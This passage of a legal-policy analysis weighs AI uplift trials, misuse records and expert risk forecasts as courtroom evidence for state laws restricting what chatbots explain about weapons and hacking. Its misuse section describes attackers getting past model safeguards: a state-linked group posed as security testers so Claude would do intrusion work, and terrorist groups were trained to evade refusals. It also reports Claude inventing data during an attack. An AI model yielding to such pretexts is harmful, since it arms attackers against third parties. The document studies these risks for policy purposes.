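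### Why test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Several of the models that raised novices' scores so much at a computer were also available in the laboratory trial. The form of the questions may be part of the explanation. Experts write test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense.

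Manual skill matters too. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Many people used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice with the models might not have been enough to improve results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

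The models' mistakes explain another part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) is a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. In one task, people had to choose materials on a computer and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them used a combination and a method that could have worked. Many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 12 of the 56 finished, which had made it seem that most failed at the manual stage.

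On that count, as many as 41% of the people who reached the manual stage properly prepared succeeded (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the higher figure does not show what everyone would have achieved with good advice. Still, the analysis weakens the argument that people who learn from text will always fail at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

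Why the novices failed matters a good deal for an AI law. If the models largely gave them bad advice, the null result is already going out of date. But if they failed mainly because they lacked hands-on skill, a better model might not help them much, and the result would remain useful to developers for years.

### Older trials and newer models

AI companies released four frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. When new models appear this quickly, null results become outdated sooner than positive ones, because a newer model might help people with a task even if an older one did not. If a model from 2025 did help, a better model will probably help at least as much, unless its developer has added stronger safeguards.

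There is some direct evidence about newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to speed up machine-learning software with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Comparing two models, instead of a model and the internet, shows what a new model adds to the ones people already have, which will matter more as capable models spread. Anthropic also ran two biology uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview. In the one on virology protocols, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the results, protocols by people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. The improvement is clear, but a protocol with four critical failures would presumably still not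 work.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. The laboratory trial could therefore understate the danger from a disaffected biology graduate, even if its results for novices were accurate. METR would like to see trials with teams of experts, but notes that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define.

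A state could combine this evidence into a respectable argument that current models would produce more uplift than the 2025 models did. But that argument is a prediction, and Scalia refused to let California fill the gaps in its studies with one. A judge would probably accept that a more accurate model gives better advice. It is much less certain that the judge would accept a specific, untested figure for how many more novices would finish the work.

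### Hacking with and without AI

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on hacking between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave half of its 157 participants AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All participants attempted three complete simulated attacks. AI made little statistically significant difference to how many people finished, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained people.

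Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. In the computer-based biology trial, by contrast, 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts people who were refused and the second counts people who did not complain. Questions about laboratory technique may also look more innocent than requests for help breaking into a network.

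The hacking trial is weak evidence about current risk. By December 2026, models were breaking into hardened test networks without human help, and a person who can hand the whole job to a model does not need to become a better hacker. A developer could still cite the trial against a law that restricts explanations of hacking, the kind of law most likely to face strict scrutiny. The state would have a stronger case if it relied on evidence of what models do alone.

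### Compared with the studies in *Brown*

| | Studies in *Brown* | Uplift studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Mostly absent, though some experiments used it | Used in the laboratory and hacking trials and in part of the computer-based one |
| Size of effect | Tiny | Large on computer-based questions, uncertain and probably modest in the laboratory |
| Outcome measured | Aggressive feelings, completed words, loud noises | Graded plans, correct answers, finished laboratory tasks |
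| Comparison with other sources | Cartoons had similar effects | The control group has the internet |
| Distance from the final harm | A loud noise is far from an assault | A harmless laboratory task is far from a mass killing |

The uplift studies are plainly better science for this purpose, and they measure something more useful to a court. A child who makes a louder noise after playing a game may never hurt anyone, and people can commit assaults without ever having reacted that way. But anyone who wants to make a pathogen in a laboratory has to do laboratory work, so a trial that showed large gains in such work would bear directly on whether an attack was possible.

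A state relying on today's uplift studies could cite a trial that found a large effect or one that measured an outcome close to the work of an attack, but not yet a trial that did both. The large effect comes from questions answered at a computer, and the trial with the realistic outcome found no significant effect.

### What each side would argue

The government would begin with the computer-based trial, in which AI more than tripled novices' accuracy and lifted them above experts on the virology test. It would say that the laboratory trial weakly supports the same conclusion, since the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step. It would cite the SecureBio and RAND analysis to argue that so few people finished because the models gave bad advice, and that newer models give better advice. The government would then argue that it has randomized evidence that models help people beyond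 what the internet provides, and a documented reason to expect the help to increase, so it is not asking the court to defer to a guess.

The challenger would answer that the trial closest to real laboratory work found slightly fewer successes with AI than without. The researchers had chosen that measure of success before the trial, whereas much of the state's explanation comes from analyses done after the results were known. Such analyses are a good source of ideas for another trial, but until the state runs one, it is asking the court to assume the result.

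The challenger would add that uplift on one step does not prove an attack. Participants in the laboratory had equipment and materials, and they had no reason to hide. They did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or release anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes five steps and a novice group has a one-in-ten chance at each. Its chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. A model that doubles the chance at one step raises that to 1 in 50,000. If any other step is impossible for the group, the model's help makes no difference.

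The government can fairly reply to the arithmetic that the same model might help with every step. Doubling the chance of success at all five would raise the overall chance to about 1 in 3,100, a 32-fold increase. But no trial has measured uplift across a whole sequence like this. Some steps, such as buying materials without attracting attention, have little to do with the skills the laboratory trial tested. The figure also doesn't account for how many people would make an attempt.

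On the present evidence, the challenger should win this point in a case about biology. The state can prove that models help novices answer hard questions, which is a causal effect of the speech and more than California proved in *Brown*, but it cannot yet prove that they help novices do the work. A trial of 2026 models with several hundred people in each group could change that, especially if the researchers registered the main outcome in advance and included people with some biological training. If such a trial showed even a doubling in the number who finished, the parties would instead dispute whether that help would lead to an attack.

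## Recorded misuse and smaller harms

The volunteers in an uplift trial don't want to hurt anyone, so a trial can't show how many real attackers use AI models or what those attackers gain from them. Records of actual misuse can show some of this. Most come from developers that investigate suspicious accounts, or from criminal cases in which police found an attacker's chats. By late 2026, these records had documented a great deal of computer crime and a number of violent plots, but no biological attack.

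### Break-ins carried out by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

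Anthropic inferred that percentage from the pattern of activity. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, faster than a person could by hand. The mismatch between the data going into Claude and the text coming out also suggested that Claude was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to someone.

This is good evidence that AI did most of the work, but it doesn't show that the break-ins would have failed without AI. The group was well funded and relied mainly on standard open-source tools, and a government can hire hackers. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

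The victims' losses are clearer in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organizations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A state could prove harms like these without relying on forecasts.

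### Attackers who consulted chatbots

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus had researched powerful explosions in January.

Those records prove what Bartkus asked, but it is much harder to prove that the answers made a difference. Prosecutors alleged that an accomplice shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor that month, then stayed for two weeks while the two ran experiments in a garage. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, the accomplice had started buying the chemical in October 2022, more than two years before the chat, and kept handwritten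 explosives equations at home. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that investigators could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained that chemical. The two men may already have known everything the chatbot told Bartkus.

Florida's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, on where and when to shoot. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* describes a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for the alleged advice. Even if the allegation is true, a student at the university could have worked out for himself when and where the campus was busy.

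The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, according to its *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). These plots are evidence that violent people use chatbots, though they also use search engines and maps.

There is richer evidence about Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 of its former members. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions had set up AI units, and that Islamic State had trained commanders to get around safeguards. The factions used chatbots to plan attacks and make bombs more powerful. One faction also used AI to copy motorcycle jumps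 from a film, and eighteen fighters died practicing them. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI was still conventional.

Secondhand accounts often make the AI's role sound more certain than it is. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a partly AI-generated database of AI incidents, calls the chatbots' role in deadly attacks "pivotal". It bases this on an article reporting that chatbots had supplied information. A state should cite the underlying chats and court filings instead, because a developer could easily discredit an entry like this.

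### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Binance's own account of the theft includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the attackers used Binance's AI tool on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and a malicious file, were traditional, and "none of it required a model." Segal's company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so it benefits when people worry about fake interviews. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting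 Segal, because anyone can go through the steps and ask which needed AI.

A third explanation appears in the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means letting AI write software without checking it closely. The same theft can therefore be attributed to the attackers' use of AI, the victim's AI tools or its employees' habits.

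The loss was more than six times New York's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, if a theft counts as property damage. But the state's definition covers a cyberattack only if it lacks meaningful human oversight, and people seem to have directed this attack for months. To blame the loss on AI, a state would have to show that the thieves could not have reached the money without the tool. Even then, the theft would mainly support a rule about how companies secure their internal AI tools, which has little to do with what a chatbot may tell the public.

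### Biology research with unclear aims

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, and believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. In one, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system. Anthropic found that the users had evaded its regional restrictions and some had disguised what they were working on.

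The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying of a project planned for a military institute that the company did not know whether "the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Weber may be right, but a court would probably give more weight to Klein's uncertainty because his team had investigated the accounts.

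The cases show that scientists with access to laboratories want these models enough to hide who they are. They provide much less evidence about novices working alone, the attackers assumed in most arguments for restricting what chatbots may explain. Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

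### Gaps in the evidence

Developers decide what to publish, and Anthropic says that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Its larger dataset covers only 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That percentage can't show how common misuse is among all users, and it leaves out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model in private. A state relying on these reports would have much the same gap in its record as the government had in *Playboy*.

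Anthropic also has no comparison group for measuring uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. It judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but its investigators never see the same criminals working without AI. Their view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is informed and probably correct, but it is still an opinion.

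Criminal cases rarely include people who got bad advice from a chatbot and gave up, so the known cases could make chatbots look more useful to attackers than they are. The known cases also omit attackers who succeeded without getting caught, which makes the total harm look smaller than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. The bird flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because Anthropic's filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. That suggests the safeguards worked and that an unprotected model would have helped more, but we can't tell from this case how much more. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards may have stopped it, or criminals may have been content with cheaper models.

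When prevention succeeds, a state has less harm to cite as evidence. In October 2026 police in Sydney charged a man who had allegedly discussed a mass shooting at a childcare center with Claude. Singh (2026), in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*, reports that Interpol had flagged the chats. A court should not treat a plot as imaginary just because police stopped it. But the developer would argue that the case shows monitoring can work and is a less restrictive alternative to limiting what the model says.

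### Past chemical and biological attacks

No recorded biological attack has involved AI, so a state would have to use older attacks as evidence about attackers. The obvious example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and several years to work. Yet when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 its impure sarin killed 13 people in the subway and injured thousands, but the group had wanted far more deaths. In 1984 members of another religious movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

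GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, or roughly one a year for this poison alone. None caused mass casualties, because the attackers generally made crude, impure material. A state could easily use this record to prove that people keep trying to use such weapons. But it could not use the whole count to estimate *A*, the number of serious attempts at mass murder, because many people who obtain ricin want to kill one person.

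The count is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it can't distinguish a very small risk from none. If each of 40 plots had a 1% chance of causing mass casualties, all 40 would still fail about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The count does make a high success rate unlikely, since with a 7% chance each, all 40 would fail only about one time in twenty. Most of the attackers it covers also had no AI model to consult.

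Both sides could use this history to argue about AI. The state could point to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans and which the FBI concluded were sent by a government biodefense scientist. It would say that skill separates attacks that kill from attacks that fail, and that a model can now supply that skill. The developer would answer that Aum had scientists too, and that advice didn't replace practical skill for most of the novices in the laboratory trial. The history proves that willing attackers exist and that technical failure has often stopped them, but not that a chatbot would fix those failures.

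### From smaller harms to catastrophe

The state would argue that the recorded harms are the start of the problem it fears. In *Turner*, Congress was predicting more of a harm that had already begun. This suggests that an early harm is good evidence of a later one when the same people could cause both in much the same way.

Computer crime comes fairly close to meeting that test. Criminals who use AI agents to rob 40 companies could rob 400, and the same kind of attack could cause a billion-dollar loss if the targets were larger or more numerous. Mass deaths are further from meeting it, because most of the recorded intrusions stole data without causing physical damage. At one energy company, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could control the current in customers' car chargers, but extortionists have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

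Biology fails the test because there is no recorded AI-assisted outbreak, even a small one, from which to predict a larger one. A car bomb requires different materials and skills from a pathogen, and it doesn't spread. Bartkus's attack and Boko Haram's past interest in mass-casualty weapons are evidence of motive, so they help the state show that someone might attempt a biological attack, but not that a model's answers about virology would make the attempt more likely to succeed.

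A court might decide that proof of a smaller problem supports only a narrower law, like the one on fraudulent medal claims that Congress passed after *Alvarez*. On that view, bomb plots that involved chatbots might justify a law against giving bomb-making instructions to someone with an evident violent purpose, but they would not justify restricting answers about viruses. Section 842(p) already partly covers giving such bomb-making instructions.

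A state that cites computer crime to justify a law would still have to write one that matches its evidence. If the law applied only to catastrophes, it would not cover the thefts and extortion in the record, and the developer would call it underinclusive. If it covered all help with breaking into networks, it would also block help for security testers, who find flaws so that companies can fix them. The Chinese group was able to fool Claude by posing as security testers because real testers make the same requests.

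The developer would also object that AI's contribution is clearest in the break-ins, which a state might be able to regulate as conduct. When attackers only asked a chatbot for advice, the law would be restricting speech, and nobody has shown that the advice mattered in those cases.

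## Expert risk estimates and the rules for expert evidence

Test results, trials and crime reports each cover part of the chain of events from a model to a catastrophe. To get a number for the whole chain, including how many people will attempt an attack, researchers have had to ask experts for their best guess. Some estimates are alarming enough that a state would want to present them in court. But the estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, and nobody can yet check which are right.

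### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Only 15% of those contacted took part, which is fairly normal for so large a survey, but worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

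Those figures would be little help to a state defending a law on weapons instructions, because AI might cause extinction in ways unrelated to what a chatbot tells a user. A more relevant question was about AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses, which 73% of the respondents who were asked thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the state needs evidence that it is likely.

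The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, compared subject experts with "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, against 3% for the median biological risk expert. The corresponding figures for extinction from the same cause were 0.01% and 1%.

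### The added risk of an epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about AI models directly in a more recent study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

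The yearly chance rises by 1.2 percentage points, and each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year (0.012 × 100,000). This is a long-run average, and most years would have no such epidemic. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would be about 14% at the higher rate (1 − 0.985¹⁰) and 3% at the lower one.

The toll could be much higher if the epidemic were worse than the minimum. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

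| Estimate | Yearly chance | Deaths per event | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: AI matches the top virology team | 0.3% → 1.5% | 100,000 (minimum) | 1,200 |
| Williams and colleagues: AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 0.3% → 1.25% | 100,000 (minimum) | 950 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.3% → 0.4% | 100,000 (minimum) | 100 |
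| *Dual Use AI Capabilities*: more graduates can make pathogens and plan attacks | 0.15% → 1.0% | About 1.4 million (implied) | 12,000 |

The third row is one of the few estimates of the link between restriction and benefit. Compared with the second row, it implies at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. But that reduction depends on a package of safeguards. Developers would keep their models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Those checks restrict sales, not speech, so the state could not credit the whole reduction to a limit on models. The developer would ask how much of the reduction the checks could achieve alone.

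All of these figures rest on medians, which don't show how much experts disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, and a quarter were lower still. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected toll from all causes would be 5 deaths a year at the bottom of that range, 300 at the median and 1,000 at the top.

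The second survey is also awkward for the state because it took place after o3 had reached the level that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the median was still 0.3%. The two groups were different, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's result. Another possible explanation is that the experts in the first survey thought this level of skill was years away. When asked to imagine it arriving by early 2026, they may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced much faster in every respect. Their 1.5% would then be the risk in that world, not the effect of this skill alone. A conditional forecast like this can show correlation without showing causation, which was Scalia's complaint about the studies in *Brown*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge even for AI forecasting systems that match the best humans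 on ordinary questions.

### Estimates from 2026

Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. The death threshold is close to the one in New York's definition of catastrophic risk, so the state would want to cite the survey.

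However, the forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The 62% figure is therefore better support for rules about AI in power grids than for limits on what a chatbot may explain. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

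### Reliability

Small changes in wording can change these estimates a lot. In the 2023 survey, one random group gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Another gave a median of 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, even though that category includes loss of control. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

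Critics think the survey's questions create some of the concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed extinction. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and the answers gave little sign of concern about an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Both sides may be right, since people can think a disaster has a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely.

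The evidence about forecasts of AI's abilities is better, and most of those forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking benchmark.

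The state would argue that people who keep underestimating AI are probably underestimating its dangers too, but the laboratory trial is a good reason to doubt this. Before seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the three core tasks, and only 5.2% did. The virologists, who know the work best, expected 40%. So forecasters have underestimated the models but overestimated what people can do with them. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far, which also suggests that real-world effects can lag well behind what models can do.

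A forecast of catastrophe depends partly on how many people want to cause one, and someone who predicts benchmark scores perfectly may know nothing about would-be attackers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 tournament questions that now have answers with their views on long-term danger, and found almost no correlation. A judge therefore could not use track records to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% and the experts' estimate of 1%.

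Waiting ten years would not settle whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5% either, because a decade without an epidemic of this kind would be 97% likely at the lower risk and 86% likely at the higher.

### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

At a federal trial, the state would normally present a forecast through an expert witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court and rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. A later decision extended this review to experts whose knowledge is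 not strictly scientific.

A randomized laboratory trial should satisfy the rules for expert evidence without much trouble, because it has a written method and a margin of error that anyone can calculate. Forecasts are more difficult because nobody knows the error rate for forecasts of epidemics that have never happened. Researchers have tested forecasting on questions with known answers, and in the tournament the group median was clearly more accurate than the typical individual. The survey's respondents would also not be in court for cross-examination, although Rule 703 lets an expert rely on their answers if others in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material.

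A judge would probably let the expert explain what the survey found. The developer would then argue that a median opinion does not measure risk, and would cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which the Supreme Court said that judges need not accept a conclusion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

A bigger risk for the state than exclusion is that the judge admits its forecast but remains unsure, in which case the state could still lose. Judges screen experts mainly to protect juries, and a judge usually decides alone whether to block a law. Judges in that position often admit doubtful testimony and give it little weight.

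### Legislative facts and statutory findings

Courts are less strict about proof of legislative facts, which are general facts that bear on what the law should be, such as whether AI models make epidemics more likely. Adjudicative facts are facts about the parties, such as whether a particular company released a particular model in May. The federal rule on accepting facts without formal proof covers only adjudicative facts, so judges can take legislative facts from briefs, articles or their own reading. Breyer drew on long lists of articles this way in *Brown*.

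A state could therefore put a survey in its brief without calling a witness, and outside groups could do the same for either side. But the other side could not cross-examine anyone about the survey, as Scalia's objection to research outside the record suggests. Appeals courts also tend to reconsider legislative facts more freely than a trial judge's findings about the parties, so a state that won on legislative facts at trial could still lose on them on appeal.

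A legislature can also write findings into the statute. Rule 702 does not bind legislators, so they could declare, based on one survey, that AI has multiplied the risk of an epidemic by five. That declaration would add little to the survey as evidence. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court held that deference to a legislative finding cannot limit a court's inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake. Findings can also be wrong. Congress had found that no medical school taught a certain abortion procedure, but the Court noted in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) that trial testimony showed some did. The Court still upheld the law, partly because legislatures have wide discretion when medical evidence is uncertain, though under *Brown* they have no such discretion over content-based speech laws.

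### Early hearings

A judge may effectively decide the dispute long before a trial, because developers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case continues. At that stage judges accept written statements and secondhand evidence that they might exclude later, which helps a state that relies on surveys.

The government still bears the burden of proof. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the federal government wanted to stop a small religious group from importing a hallucinogenic tea, and the case arose under a statute that applies a version of strict scrutiny. The trial judge thought the evidence about health risks was evenly balanced. The government argued that the group should lose a tie because it had asked for the court order. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the government has the same burden at an early hearing as at trial.

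A state should therefore have its evidence ready before the law takes effect, because a hearing can come within weeks and the first laboratory trial took more than a year just to set up. A survey is quicker, so a state may be tempted to rely on one too heavily.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

The best evidence that a model gives dangerous help may be the model's output. A court can seal that output and limit access to the lawyers and approved experts. It can also review the output privately, but judges dislike deciding a case on material that one side has not seen. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the federal government filed classified evidence that it withheld from the company. The Supreme Court said it had relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed that in a separate opinion.

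The problem is smaller for capability evaluations because the developer already has the model. The state can show the company its own model's answers without revealing much that is new to it, as long as the public does not see them. But revealing intelligence about would-be attackers could expose an informant or warn a suspect, and the state's evidence about attackers is already its weakest. California or New York might also have to persuade a federal agency to share such intelligence.

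### Developers' warnings as evidence against them

Some people who build AI have given grave warnings about it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Coxon added that many executives choose sensible-sounding words in public but express fear in private. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of that risk over the next ten years. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano warned in the same week of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

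Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. But a party's own statement is admissible against it, and so is an employee's statement about their work if they made it while employed. The state could therefore use Anthropic's system cards if Anthropic sued. Coxon's posts after resigning probably would not qualify, though Coxon could testify about what executives had said. If xAI sued, none of these statements would count as an admission by xAI. If a trade association sued, the state would have to argue that its members' warnings count as the association's own.

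Admissible statements can still prove very little. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which names the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and does not mention chatbots that explain virology. A company leader's fear is one more expert estimate. Company leaders have unusually good information about the models but no special knowledge of terrorists, and they may have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful.

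Narrow, technical admissions are stronger evidence than general risk estimates. For example, Anthropic's judgment that a particular model could significantly help people with basic training concerns the speech a law might restrict. But a state should be careful about relying on such admissions in court, because disclosure laws depend on candid risk assessments, and companies will write less candid ones if every warning helps the government defend a ban.

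### Whether a probability can be an actual problem

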